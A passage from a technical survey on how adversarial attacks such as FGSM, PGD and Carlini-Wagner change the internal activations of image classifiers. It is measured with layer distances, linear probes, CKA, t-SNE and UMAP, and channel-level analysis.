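An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops just past the boundary, as in the first row. This would also explain why Carlini-Wagner caused the smallest shifts in the intermediate layers. The FGSM and BIM curves look like the second and third rows. Near the output, much of the difference between the attacks may therefore come from how confident the network is in the wrong label.

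Before checkpoint 10, average normalised distances were always lower with the cosine measure than with the Euclidean one. Steinberg and Munro suggest that this is because cosine distance ignores changes in length. Another reason is that, for vectors of equal length, cosine distance is proportional to the square of Euclidean distance, so a shift of a fifth of the typical Euclidean distance is 0.2 on the Euclidean measure but about 0.04 on the cosine measure. This squaring may be part of the reason a cosine curve seems to stay flat and then rise sharply.

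The averages leave out the 1,557 images on which FGSM failed. Their activations probably moved less, so the curve likely overstates FGSM's average effect. The three attacks' curves also cover different sets of images. The experiment has no random-noise control and no comparison with target-class samples.

### Does random noise grow too?

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, compared how far adversarial perturbations and Gaussian noise shift the activations at each layer of Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They attacked three networks at once, including Inception v3, with four FGSM steps and a budget of 16/255, and averaged the results over 30 images. At the top layer, the attack shifted the activations far more than the noise did. The sample is small, but the difference fits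 the theory that a perturbation's direction matters more than its size.

Their work on denoisers, networks that clean an image before the classifier receives it, gives stronger evidence. Inception v3 had an accuracy of 14.4% on images attacked with a budget of 16/255. A denoiser trained to restore the original pixels cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell to 13.8%. The remaining error grew from layer to layer and ended up nearly as large as it was for the uncleaned images. Another denoiser, trained to restore the original logits, left more pixel error than the attack itself had caused. But its error at the final layer was close to that of random noise, and accuracy rose to 69.2%, compared with 76.7% on the original images. A smaller pixel change can therefore produce a larger shift at the final layer.

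Liao and colleagues divided each shift by the size of the original activations, while Steinberg and Munro divided it by the distance between different images' activations. If a layer's activation vectors have length 100 but lie only 10 apart, a shift of 8 is 0.08 on the first scale and 0.8 on the second. Curves from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison with harmless changes, using two ResNets and two VGG networks (stacks of convolutions without skip connections) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At each stage, they divided the squared length of the shift by the number of activations, then divided the result by the previous stage's value to get a growth factor. For each transition between stages, they set a limit three standard deviations above the average growth under random crops,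 horizontal flips and random noise.

With a budget of 8/255, 93.91% of FGSM images exceeded at least one limit. The figure was 99.94% for PGD and 76.43% for Carlini-Wagner. The average over these attacks and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, was 87.51%, compared with 3.57% for the harmless changes. The attack figures include failed attacks, unlike Steinberg and Munro's.

The figure for harmless changes is low partly because Yun and colleagues derived the limits from such changes. Crops and flips are also poor controls for growth. A flip changes pixels by far more than 8/255, so its growth factors are measured relative to a large input change and may stay small even if the deep layers change considerably. Noise of the same size as the attack is a fairer comparison.

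Yun and colleagues conclude that the shift grows mainly in a few large jumps, because the largest growth factor made up 70.17% of the sum of all factors on average. But growth factors multiply from layer to layer, so the largest factor's share of the sum exaggerates its contribution. With factors of 10, 3, 3 and 3, the first makes up 53% of the sum, but the other three together multiply the shift by 27.

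On CIFAR-10, the biggest jump most often came at the logits, which is where Steinberg and Munro found a dip in a ResNet-18 on the same dataset. The different divisors can account for this. Suppose a shift has the same length in the 512 pooled activations as in the ten logits. Dividing its square first by 512 and then by 10 gives a growth factor of 51, although the shift hasn't grown. The effect shrinks as the number of classes rises, and the location of the biggest jump in the two ResNets changes in the same way:

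| Dataset | Logits | Growth factor if length stays constant | Most frequent place of the biggest jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 51 | into the logits |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5 | third to fourth group of blocks |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.5 | third to fourth group of blocks |

In the VGG networks, the shift on ImageNet grew most at the first stage, so where a shift grows most also varies with the architecture.

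Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, matched their noise to each perturbation more closely, giving it the same mean and standard deviation. But they compared heatmaps instead of activations. They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark the image regions that matter most to a layer's part in the prediction. In a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, the heatmaps of attacked images resembled those of the original images less than the heatmaps of noisy images did. Similarity was lowest at the first convolutions of the fourth and fifth blocks.

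This is limited evidence about activations, because a heatmap can change when the gradients change, even if the activations hardly move. The images came from DLFuzz, a software-testing tool designed both to raise the scores of competing classes and to activate selected neurons. Some of the deviation may come from that second goal, which FGSM doesn't have.

Renkhoff and colleagues also counted "compromised" layers, meaning layers where an attacked image's heatmap was less similar to the original than the median noisy image's heatmap was. By this definition, noise compromises each layer half the time. In a shorter conference version, they used 93 adversarial images, all that DLFuzz could make from 1,000 originals. They put the chance of compromising a layer at 40% for DLFuzz's standard strength and 80% for double that strength. The standard attack therefore compromised layers no more often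 than noise, which is hard to reconcile with the lower medians they report for most layers. Their claim that an attack can succeed by compromising only a few layers depends on the same threshold.

### What the shift looks like in one channel

A distance adds up changes over a whole layer, so it can be the same whether an attack strengthens the responses on an object or creates new ones in the background. To see where responses changed, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, plotted individual channels from the middle of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In one example, a PGD attack with ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale changed the predicted label from "digital clock" to "space heater". On the original picture, the plotted channel responded mostly to informative regions. After the attack, it also responded in irrelevant regions, and its activation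 map looked noisy.

Xie and colleagues say that this noise is easy to see but hard to measure, especially when comparing networks, because changing the architecture or the training changes the scale of all the activations. As an indirect test, they added four blocks that smooth the channels to an adversarially trained ResNet-152 and trained the whole network together. Accuracy under a ten-step targeted PGD attack was 52.5% without the blocks and 55.7% with them. This suggests that the noise does some harm, though the blocks may also have helped in other ways, and most of the accuracy came from adversarial training alone.

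*First line of defense* (2024) shows similar noisy channels in another ResNet-50, but in maps chosen to best illustrate the effect. Xie and colleagues describe their first example as randomly selected. Neither set of pictures reliably shows how many channels become noisy.

### Comparing whole sets of images

Some studies compare the arrangement of many images instead of measuring how far each one moved. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of n images, subtract the average activation vector at a layer and list the dot product of every pair of images in an n×n table. Let K be the table for the originals and L the table for their attacked versions. Then

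CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the products. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional, so that the images have kept the same pattern of similarities, and 0 if the tables have nothing in common.

Cianfarani and colleagues attacked a wide 28-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD at 8/255, and ResNet-50s on two small subsets of ImageNet at 4/255. In ordinarily trained networks, CKA between clean and adversarial activations stayed high in the early layers (up to the first third of the network on the ImageNet subsets) but fell to nearly zero by the last layer.

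High CKA in the early layers only means that the shift there is small compared with the differences between images. To first order, that shift already accounts for the whole rise in the loss, so the early layers still matter to the error.

CKA also misses some large changes. If an attack adds the same vector to every image's activations, CKA stays at 1 because its calculation subtracts the average activation. If an attack gave every cat image the activations of a dog and every dog image those of a cat, cats would still resemble other cats, and CKA could be 1 even with every label wrong. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) warns that linear CKA has several known weaknesses and that the choice of similarity measure can substantially affect the results. Cianfarani and colleagues repeated some of their experiments with other measures, though, and report similar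 findings.

In adversarially trained networks, CKA between original and attacked images remained high throughout the network. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) reported the same for networks that learn by matching different views of the same image. High CKA does not guarantee correct classification. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Cianfarani and colleagues correctly classified 98.2% of attacked training images but only 44.2% of attacked test images.

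Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, measured distances between individual images on t-SNE maps. t-SNE plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions, keeping close neighbours together as far as possible. The researchers made one map for each layer, with both original and attacked CIFAR-10 images on it. They counted an original and its attacked version as overlapping if the two lay closer together than the original and the nearest original of another class. They attacked the images with 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

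In a wide ResNet of the same design, nearly all pairs overlapped in the early layers and almost none did by the end. The overlap had practically vanished after the first block of the last group when perturbations were limited to 8/255 per pixel, and one block later when their Euclidean length was limited to 0.5. This difference is unsurprising, since a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel can have a length of up to 1.74, more than three times the other limit.

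The second network, DENSER, came from an automated architecture search. Under the 8/255 attack, its overlap dropped sharply at an early convolution, recovered almost completely a few layers later and then fell to zero. The recovery may be real, because a layer can shrink the attack's shift relative to the differences between images, but t-SNE could also have caused it. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which t-SNE draws two clear clusters from points that are nearly the same distance from each other. In another example, a single badly placed point makes t-SNE draw two obvious clusters as a shapeless blob. A gap on the map therefore doesn't prove that there is a gap between the activations. Applying the same overlap test to the activations themselves would avoid this problem.

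Valentim and colleagues used one trained copy of each network. They tried to retrain the models and reproduce the wide ResNet's results, but failed. The exact block where the overlap disappears may therefore be specific to the copy they used.

### Equal distances, different labels

Even an undistorted distance doesn't determine what happens to the label. Take a final layer with three activations, h = (3, 2, 2), in which the true class's logit equals the first activation and a wrong class's logit equals the second. The true class leads by 1. Three shifts of the same length have three different effects:

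| Shift | Length | True class's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (−1.5, +1.5, 0) | 2.12 | −2 |
| (+1.5, −1.5, 0) | 2.12 | 4 |
| (0, 0, +2.12) | 2.12 | 1 |

The first shift causes an error, the second makes the network more confident in the right answer, and the third has no effect, yet all three would have the same normalised distance. A real attack changes the label, so some of the shift at the last layer must lie along the direction that affects the label, but we can't tell how much from the distance. We also can't tell where the activations end up. An attacked cat image with a normalised distance of 1 could be among the dogs, among the frogs, or in a region where no real image lies.

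*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) adds some information about direction by comparing each image's activations in a 20-layer ResNet with class centres, the average activations of each class. The cosine similarity between an original image and its own class centre gradually rose from layer to layer, but adversarial images did not follow this pattern. An attacked cat image therefore loses its resemblance to the average cat, but this comparison doesn't show whether it becomes more like the average dog.

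## Whether the adversarial image resembles its target class inside the network

When a network labels an attacked image of a cat "dog", its last layer must score "dog" highest, but the activations in earlier layers could resemble those of a dog image, a cat image or neither. The distance between the clean and attacked images' activations can't distinguish these cases. Researchers have therefore tried to classify attacked images from each layer's activations, to find the layer at which the wrong class first appears.

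### Reading a class from one layer

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a single layer, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For an image x, the probe at layer k computes one logit per class,

z = A_k φ_k(x) + c_k,

where A_k holds one row of weights per class and c_k one constant per class. Softmax follows, as in the network's own last stage. After the fourth group of blocks in Steinberg and Munro's ResNet, for example, a CIFAR-10 probe would take 8,192 activations as input and have 81,930 parameters.

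Researchers train the probe on unaltered images with their correct labels, so it learns which directions in the layer separate cats from dogs. They keep it linear to limit how much it can compute itself. A large enough classifier could identify the class from the raw pixels, so its accuracy wouldn't show what the layer had already computed. A linear probe works well only if the layer has already separated the classes.

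The probes then give an attacked image a probability for every class at every layer. These probabilities should be compared with those for unaltered images, because early probes are inaccurate even on those. Suppose an early probe assigns "dog" an average probability of 30% for real dogs and 10% for cats. An attacked cat that scores 28% would be nearly as dog-like at that layer as the average real dog, even though 28% is a low probability.

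### The target class appears late

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) put probes throughout a 152-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They attacked the full classifier on 128 images with a budget of 8/255, choosing a wrong target class for each. At most layers, the probes classified the attacked images almost as accurately as the originals. Accuracy collapsed only at the very last layers, and the average probability of the target class rose only there. They concluded that the intermediate activations keep the character of the original class.

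With 128 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, small compared with the sharp drop in accuracy at the end. The sample is therefore large enough to show the main pattern, but not to identify the exact layer where it starts.

The paper doesn't name the algorithm behind these attacks. Its robustness tests use Auto-PGD, so an iterative attack seems likely here too. It uses FGSM only to generate images for adversarial training. The probe results may not hold for FGSM, which takes a single step and so can't refine its effect on the last layer.

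It is also unclear how much of the network was trained on CIFAR-10. According to one figure's description, only the linear heads were trained on that dataset, on top of a frozen model. If the main experiment used the same setup, the "full classifier" was itself a probe on the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet. The result would then show how general-purpose image features react to an attack, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 from the start might behave differently.

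*Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports the same pattern in ResNet152 models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It uses the same architecture and dataset, so it adds little evidence about other networks.

### Attacking the probes themselves

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes. They computed perturbations that made the probe at one layer misclassify images, then tested the same perturbed images on the probes at all the other layers. The results form a grid, with the attacked layer on one axis and the layer being read on the other.

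They show the rows for layers 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53 in detail, using 512 attacks at 8/255. In each case, accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero, while layers far from it mostly kept their accuracy. Over the whole grid, the layers formed roughly three groups: early, middle and late. An attack on a layer in one group generally didn't fool the probes in the other two.

The early and middle probes failed completely under attacks aimed at them with the same perturbation budget, so they are sensitive to small pixel changes. Their stability under an ordinary attack must therefore come from the direction of the perturbation.

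A first-order calculation suggests how this can happen. Let q_j be the gradient of the loss of the probe at layer j with respect to the pixels. A single gradient-sign step against the probe at layer i changes the loss at layer j by about

ε·sign(q_i)·q_j.

If i and j are the same layer, the step produces the largest rise the budget allows. If the two gradients are unrelated, the step does no better than random signs, which are typically about 44 times less effective on a CIFAR-10 image. Neighbouring layers share most of their computation, so their gradients are probably similar, which would make groups of layers fail together. This is a guess, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan don't report the angles between these gradients.

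The separation between layers may also depend on the network or the attack. *LAFEAT* shows an attack on the 17th convolutional layer of a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 that disrupted features across the whole model and made the final labels wrong.

### A digit that changes groups halfway

Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, found a much earlier change in a small network trained on MNIST digits. The network had four convolutional layers (4, 8, 16 and 32 filters), each followed by a ReLU and max-pooling, and classified 99% of digits correctly. They attacked 2,000 digits with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3, which reduced accuracy to 1.6%.

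UMAP, which, like t-SNE, places similar vectors close together, was used instead of trained probes to reduce each image's activations at a layer to a single number. Plotting that number from layer to layer produced a line for each image. An extra constraint kept each class at a similar height across layers.

In the main example, the network labelled an attacked 0 as a 9. The lines for the original and attacked digits stayed fairly close up to the second convolution and then separated. By the fourth convolution, the attacked digit lay among the real 9s.

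The digit's resemblance to a 9 was partial, however. Cantareira and colleagues compared the changes in its activations with the difference between the average 0 and the average 9. Only four channels stood out as changing in line with that difference. Others changed a lot without any apparent connection to either class.

They repeated the analysis on MobileNet V2, a 157-layer network trained on ImageNet. PGD with ε = 0.3 and 200 steps changed the network's label for a photograph from "giant panda", with 93% confidence, to "kelpie" (an Australian sheepdog), with 99%. This time, the two lines stayed together until they split between blocks 14 and 15, near the end of the network. The split was already clear in block 15's own result, before the block added it to the output of block 14.

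| Study | Network and dataset | Attack | Method | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan | ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | Not named, 8/255 | Linear probes | The very last layers |
| Cantareira and colleagues | Four convolutions, MNIST | PGD, ε = 0.3 | One-dimensional UMAP | Splits after the second convolution, joins the 9s by the fourth |
| Cantareira and colleagues | MobileNet V2, ImageNet | PGD, ε = 0.3 | One-dimensional UMAP | Splits between blocks 14 and 15 |

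Depth probably accounts for much of the disagreement. The second of four convolutions is halfway through the small network, but only two convolutions and the output layer follow it. In all three networks, the split comes close to the output. The MobileNet result supports this explanation because it uses the same method and nominal budget as the MNIST result, yet its split comes near the end of the network. A cleaner test would be to train networks of different depths on one dataset and attack them all in the same way.

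The size of the image patch that a unit depends on may also matter. With 3×3 filters and 2×2 pooling, a unit in the small network's second convolution depends on an 8×8 patch of the digit. In the third convolution the patch is 18×18, and in the fourth it covers the entire picture. Small changes to as many as 324 pixels can therefore add up in one unit of the third convolution, compared with 64 in the second. A larger patch also contains enough of the digit to tell the closed curve of a 0 from the stem of a 9.

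An image's activations cannot resemble those of one particular class until the network has separated that class from the others. In the small network, the 4s and 9s are not clearly separated until the fourth convolution, which is also where the attacked digit's activations fall among those of the 9s. An earlier layer might have held activations typical of "4 or 9", but the 9s did not yet form a distinct group there.

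The MNIST budget is also nearly ten times 8/255, so the perturbation starts out much larger. Its size can't be the full explanation, because MobileNet's split came late even at ε = 0.3, although Cantareira and colleagues don't give the pixel scale for that network.

### How the method can create a sudden split

UMAP positions points according to their nearest neighbours, so it can make steady movement look like a jump. Suppose each layer moves an attacked digit another 20% of the way from the 0s to the 9s. Its nearest neighbours would still be 0s after two layers, at 40% of the way, but 9s after three, at 60%. The plot would show the digit switching groups between the second and third layers, although it moved the same distance in every layer.

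Probe accuracy also has a threshold, because it counts only the class with the highest logit. If the correct class leads a single rival by 6 logits, its probability is 99.8%. Cutting the lead to 2 lowers the probability to 88% but leaves the prediction unchanged. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's average probabilities are therefore better evidence than their accuracies, and a plot of the logits would be better still.

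A UMAP plot can also suggest a resemblance that isn't there. UMAP places a new image according to its nearest neighbours among the images used to build the plot, so an attacked image would appear next to some class even if its activations were unlike those of any class. This could happen, because *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that attacked images produce early-layer outputs that differ statistically from those of unattacked images. For MobileNet, the comparison images came from only five animal classes, so the plot couldn't show a resemblance to any of ImageNet's other 995 classes.

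Cantareira and colleagues acknowledge that the plot depends on how representative the comparison images are. They also report the same sudden shift in all their experiments, but they describe only two cases in detail, one digit and one photograph. Running linear probes on the small MNIST network would show whether its early change also appears with a different method.

### Probing for shapes and colours

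A probe can also test for a property that several classes share, such as a colour. In one preliminary experiment, researchers trained probes for such concepts on the image encoder of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. The encoder is a transformer rather than a convolutional network, so it splits a picture into patches and repeatedly combines information between them. The researchers labelled pictures from 36 classes of fruit and vegetables with simple concepts and trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer.

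They then used an iterative version of FGSM to make the network classify an image of a lemon as a tomato. As the attack proceeded, the probability of "ovaloid", the lemon's shape, fell in the last layer and the probability of "sphere" rose. The outputs of the "sphere" probes at layers 0 and 6 hardly changed. When the target was a banana, which is yellow like a lemon, the outputs of the "yellow" probes stayed the same at all three layers.

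The lemon's last-layer activations thus gained a property of the target class and lost a property of the lemon class, which is more than a change of label. But the concepts overlap heavily with the classes. If most of the spherical items in the training pictures are tomatoes and a few other fruits, the "sphere" probe may partly detect those fruits, and the rise in its output in the last layer would then be another measurement of the label.

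The flat readings in the early layers are limited evidence that the shape had not yet changed. The "sphere" probes work better in later layers even on normal pictures, so an early probe might miss a change that had already happened. Colour would be a better test because probes can detect it at every layer. An attack that had to change the colour would show where the change begins, but the lemon-to-banana attack did not have to, since both fruits are yellow. The researchers also doubted whether the probes measured what they were meant to, and thought the late appearance of "sphere" might be a labelling artefact.

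### Attacks that aim for resemblance

The attacks so far had one goal, a wrong answer at the output. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, instead tried to make one image's internal activations mimic those of another. The attacker picks an original image x, a target image x_t of another class and a layer k. In the form given by *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the attack then looks for the image x' that minimises

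‖φ_k(x') − φ_k(x_t)‖²,

while no pixel moves further than a fixed limit from its value in x. The objective contains no label at all.

Sabour and colleagues made a layer's activations represent a different object by changing the image too slightly for people to notice. To check this, they reconstructed pictures from the manipulated activations, and the reconstructions looked like the target images, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

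To first order, only movement along the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's activations helps an ordinary attack. Making the activations resemble the target class in the thousands of other directions does not help. A feature-matching attack, by contrast, penalises the remaining difference in every coordinate. The lack of resemblance in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's middle layers is therefore to be expected, since the attack did not optimise for it, and does not imply a limit on how far those layers' activations can be moved.

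Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, used the same idea to fool networks that the attacker can't inspect. They altered an image so that its activations in one network moved towards those of a target image, then tested the result on another network. For each original image, they picked a wrong class at random and, from a set of test images in that class, chose as the target the one whose activations were furthest from the original's.

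Perturbations were computed for CIFAR-10 images on a DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones) with ε = 0.07, about 18/255, and tested on a ResNet-50. When the perturbations were computed by matching activations at the 21st sampled layer, the ResNet-50 assigned 75.1% of the images to the chosen target class, compared with 42.5% for the best attack aimed at the DenseNet's output. With a VGG-19 in place of the DenseNet, the figures were 55.6% and 37.7%.

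These numbers suggest that the manipulated activations carried some features of the target class. If the attack had only exploited quirks of the first network, we wouldn't expect a network with a different architecture to assign the same wrong label. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. The best layers were deep in the DenseNet and in the middle of the VGG-19, where activations were already similar for images of the same class but not for images of different classes.

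On ImageNet, the same method made the ResNet-50 misclassify 80.6% of the images, but the network gave the target class for only 2.6%. Inkawhich and colleagues found no layer of the ImageNet DenseNet with well-separated classes. Moving an image's activations toward those of one kelpie picture may therefore lead to a region that contains few other kelpies, so the image can resemble its target picture without resembling the target class. The researchers suggest aiming for the average of many target-class images instead.

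### A defence built on the middle layers

If ordinary attacks leave the middle layers largely intact, a classifier could use those layers to help decide the label. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence that combines the probes' predictions so that no single layer can dominate, and gives the network several noisy copies of the picture at different resolutions. They reported that, without adversarial training, it correctly classified up to about 72% of CIFAR-10 images and 48% of CIFAR-100 images under attack at 8/255.

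Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the published code and found that the original tests had greatly overestimated its robustness. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures are from the corrected version of their report, because an error in the earlier version had allowed perturbations larger than the stated budget.

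The probe measurements still hold, because they describe attacks on the final output. But one small perturbation can mislead many layers at once, and the gradient argument shows why. Suppose m probes have unrelated gradients of similar size. To first order, a perturbation along the sum of those gradients affects each probe 1/√m as much as a perturbation of the same size aimed at that probe alone. Fooling nine probes at once would therefore take a perturbation only about three times as large as fooling one.

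Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that a standard network's last layer loses nearly all its accuracy at about 3/255. On this rough estimate, a budget of 8/255 would be enough to fool seven equally fragile layers. The real defence has other components, so the estimate doesn't predict the 11%, but it shows that independent errors at different layers give less protection than they seem to.

### Right reading, wrong label

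The layers after a residual block receive only the activations that the block outputs. So if a probe on those activations predicts "dog" and the network outputs "car", the probe and the later layers must be computing different classes from the same activations.

A layer with two activations is enough to show how. Let a positive score mean "dog" and a negative one "car":

| Image | Activations (h₁, h₂) | Probe: h₁ + 0.1h₂ | Rest of the network: 0.1h₁ + 10h₂ |
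|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | (5, 0.5) | 5.05 | 5.5 |
| Typical car | (−5, −0.5) | −5.05 | −5.5 |
| Attacked dog | (5, −0.5) | 4.95 | −4.5 |

The probe and the later layers both classify the unaltered images perfectly. The probe relies on h₁, where the classes are far apart, as probes trained briefly tend to do, because the first training steps follow the difference between the class averages. The later layers magnify the small difference between the classes in h₂. The attack shifts the activations by only a tenth of the distance between the typical dog and the typical car, which barely affects the probe's output but changes the network's label.

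Fort and Lakshminarayanan's grid tests whether real networks behave like this. Attacking a middle probe made it wrong on every image but mostly left the late predictions unchanged. If the late layers relied on the same directions as the probe, their predictions should have changed too. Attacking the output changed the label, while the middle probes stayed correct. The middle probes and the later layers of that network therefore seem to use largely different directions.

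A correct prediction from the probe therefore shows only that a linear classifier can still recover the original class from that layer's activations. Even so, to first order, the shift in activations at every layer already accounts for the whole rise in the loss, though it may lie in directions to which the probe gives almost no weight.

It also does not show that a classifier built on the layer would be robust, since the probes failed when attacked. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, assess how well each layer's features could support a robust classifier. An existing framework for this attributed a lack of robustness only to layers that reduce the number of dimensions, so it was uninformative about intermediate layers, which usually have more dimensions than the image. Wang and Cullina first project the features randomly onto fewer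 dimensions to avoid this problem.

The same geometry explains how probe readings can stay stable while the distances in the previous section grow. A normalised distance counts movement in every direction, while a probe's choice between two classes depends only on movement along the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. For example, if two images lie 100 apart on average in a layer with 32,768 activations, an attack that shifts the activations by 50 has a normalised distance of 0.5. If the shift's direction is unrelated to the probe's, it typically moves the image only 50/√32,768, or about 0.3, towards or away from the probe's boundary. An image that started 10 from the boundary would cross it only if at least 10 of the shift's 50, or a fifth of its length, lay along the probe's direction.

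A probe on the last layer before the logits is the same kind of classifier as the network's final layer and is trained on the same activations for the same task, so the two should weight those activations similarly. A shift in the activations that changes the network's label will therefore usually change the probe's output too. Some of the sharp rise in the target class at the end of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's curves may come from this growing similarity between the probes and the final classifier in later layers, rather than from the activations becoming more like those of the target class.

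Comparing the probe with real target-class images at every layer would help separate these effects. One could split each activation shift into the part that points from the original class's average towards the target class's average and the part that doesn't. If the first part made up a growing share of the shift from layer to layer, the image would be moving towards its target class. If the total shift grew while that share stayed small, the image would be moving away from its own class without approaching the target. Steinberg and Munro's distances and Fort and Lakshminarayanan's probes cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because they come from different networks and each experiment included only one of the measurements.

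## Which channels and neurons rise or fall under attack

A distance or a probe summarises a whole layer, so researchers compare individual channels (which many papers call "neurons" or "units") to see which responses an attack weakens or strengthens.

In the last layer, this comparison can be exact. After average pooling, each channel is a single number h_i, and the attack changes the target class's lead over the true class, z_t − z_y, by

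Σ_i (w_{t,i} − w_{y,i})(h'_i − h_i),

where h'_i is the channel's value for the attacked image. A channel can add to this sum in two ways. It can lose activation that counted as evidence for the true class (suppression), or gain activation that counts as evidence for the wrong class (promotion). Here is an example with four channels, invented numbers and no constants:

| Channel | Original | Attacked | Weight difference, w_t − w_y | Change in the target's lead |
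|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.5 | −1 | +1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.5 | +1 | +2 |
| C | 1 | 6 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| D | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The target class trails by 2.45 before the attack and leads by 0.8 after it. Most of this change comes from the drop in A and the rise in B. C changes the most, accounting for 78% of the shift's squared length, but it contributes only 8% of the change in the lead. D also falls, which works against the attack because D's activation supported the wrong class. A list of channels that rose and fell therefore doesn't explain an error unless it includes their weights.

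### Undoing the attack one region at a time

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured both effects starting from the pixels. They divided attacked ImageNet pictures into squares of 13×13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one square at a time and ran each partly restored picture through the network. For each square they recorded d_true, the resulting rise in the true class's logit, and d_target, the resulting fall in the target's logit. The ratio of the two is

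r = log₂(d_target / d_true).

If r is above 1, the perturbation in that square raises the target's logit more than twice as much as it lowers the true class's, so promotion dominates. If r is below −1, suppression dominates. Xu and colleagues call anything in between balanced.

For example, suppose an attacked picture of a badger has (invented) logits of 4.0 for "badger" and 9.0 for "computer". Restoring the original pixels in one square changes the logits to 4.3 and 7.8. Then d_true = 0.3, d_target = 1.2 and r = log₂(4) = 2, so promotion dominates in this square. When Xu and colleagues attacked a real badger picture with Carlini-Wagner, promotion dominated in most squares.

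The ratio ignores the size of the effect, so a square with d_true = 0.003 and d_target = 0.012 also has r = 2. Xu and colleagues therefore use the sum d_true + d_target to measure sensitivity separately, and their maps leave out the least sensitive squares. Removing one square at a time can also miss redundant perturbations. If either of two squares is enough to produce the effect, removing one changes little, and both seem unimportant.

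Xu and colleagues compared four attacks on a 101-layer ResNet and Inception v3, using 5,000 adversarial images. The attacks were iterative FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, and two methods that leave many pixels unchanged. Under iterative FGSM, the size of the perturbation in a square of the image matched the square's sensitivity less closely than under the other three. The researchers also compared the perturbations with class activation maps, which show where the evidence for a class lies. A class activation map multiplies each channel of the last convolution by its weight for the class and adds the results at every position. Iterative FGSM had the least of its perturbation's length inside the strongest 30% of the map.

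The sign function nearly guarantees a low score on this test. If every pixel changes by the same amount, any region covering 30% of the picture contains √0.3, or about 55%, of the perturbation's L2 norm. The score therefore measures how evenly an attack spreads its changes over the pixels, and gives little information about its effect on the channels.

Many of those changes are unnecessary. When Xu and colleagues restricted iterative FGSM to the most sensitive squares, the number of altered pixel values on the ResNet fell from about 266,000 to 61,000, and the attack still succeeded on 96.7% of the images. However, the largest change to any pixel value rose from 0.017 to 0.035, so the two versions didn't have the same perturbation budget.

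In another example, they attacked a picture of a flatworm to make the network output "knot", but changed only the region that supported "flatworm". This required a much larger perturbation, with a maximum length per square of 1.2 instead of 0.25. Their explanation is that the evidence for "knot" lay elsewhere in the picture, so the restricted attack could suppress the true class but could not easily promote the target.

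### Channels that match human concepts

Network dissection gives channels names that people can understand. It enlarges a channel's activation map to the size of the image, marks the positions with unusually high activation (roughly the top 5% across the dataset), and compares the marked area with areas that people have labelled, such as "lamp" or "sky". It scores the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

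Xu and colleagues applied this method to a ResNet-152 and attacked the labelled pictures with untargeted PGD. The channels whose marked areas changed most tended to match human concepts better than randomly chosen channels. The difference was statistically significant in most tests and clearer in deep layers than in early ones.

Two other examples used chosen source and target classes. When an attack turned "airliner" into "seashore", channels for aeroplanes weakened in the last group of blocks and channels for beaches strengthened. When "table lamp" became "studio couch", lamp channels weakened and sofa channels strengthened. In an early layer, a channel for blue responded to the airliner picture both before and after the attack. Sky and sea are both blue, so the attack could work without changing this channel, as with "yellow" in the lemon-to-banana attack.

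Xu and colleagues call a channel a concept detector if its best IoU is above 0.04, so a "lamp" channel could respond mostly to other things. At an IoU of 0.04, a channel's marked area and a labelled area of the same size share only 8% of their area. They also rank channels by interpretability, using the average IoU over all concepts. This places a channel with an IoU of 0.01 for each of fifty concepts above one with an IoU of 0.3 for a single concept, although the second is much easier to interpret.

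### Bird-head channels without bird heads

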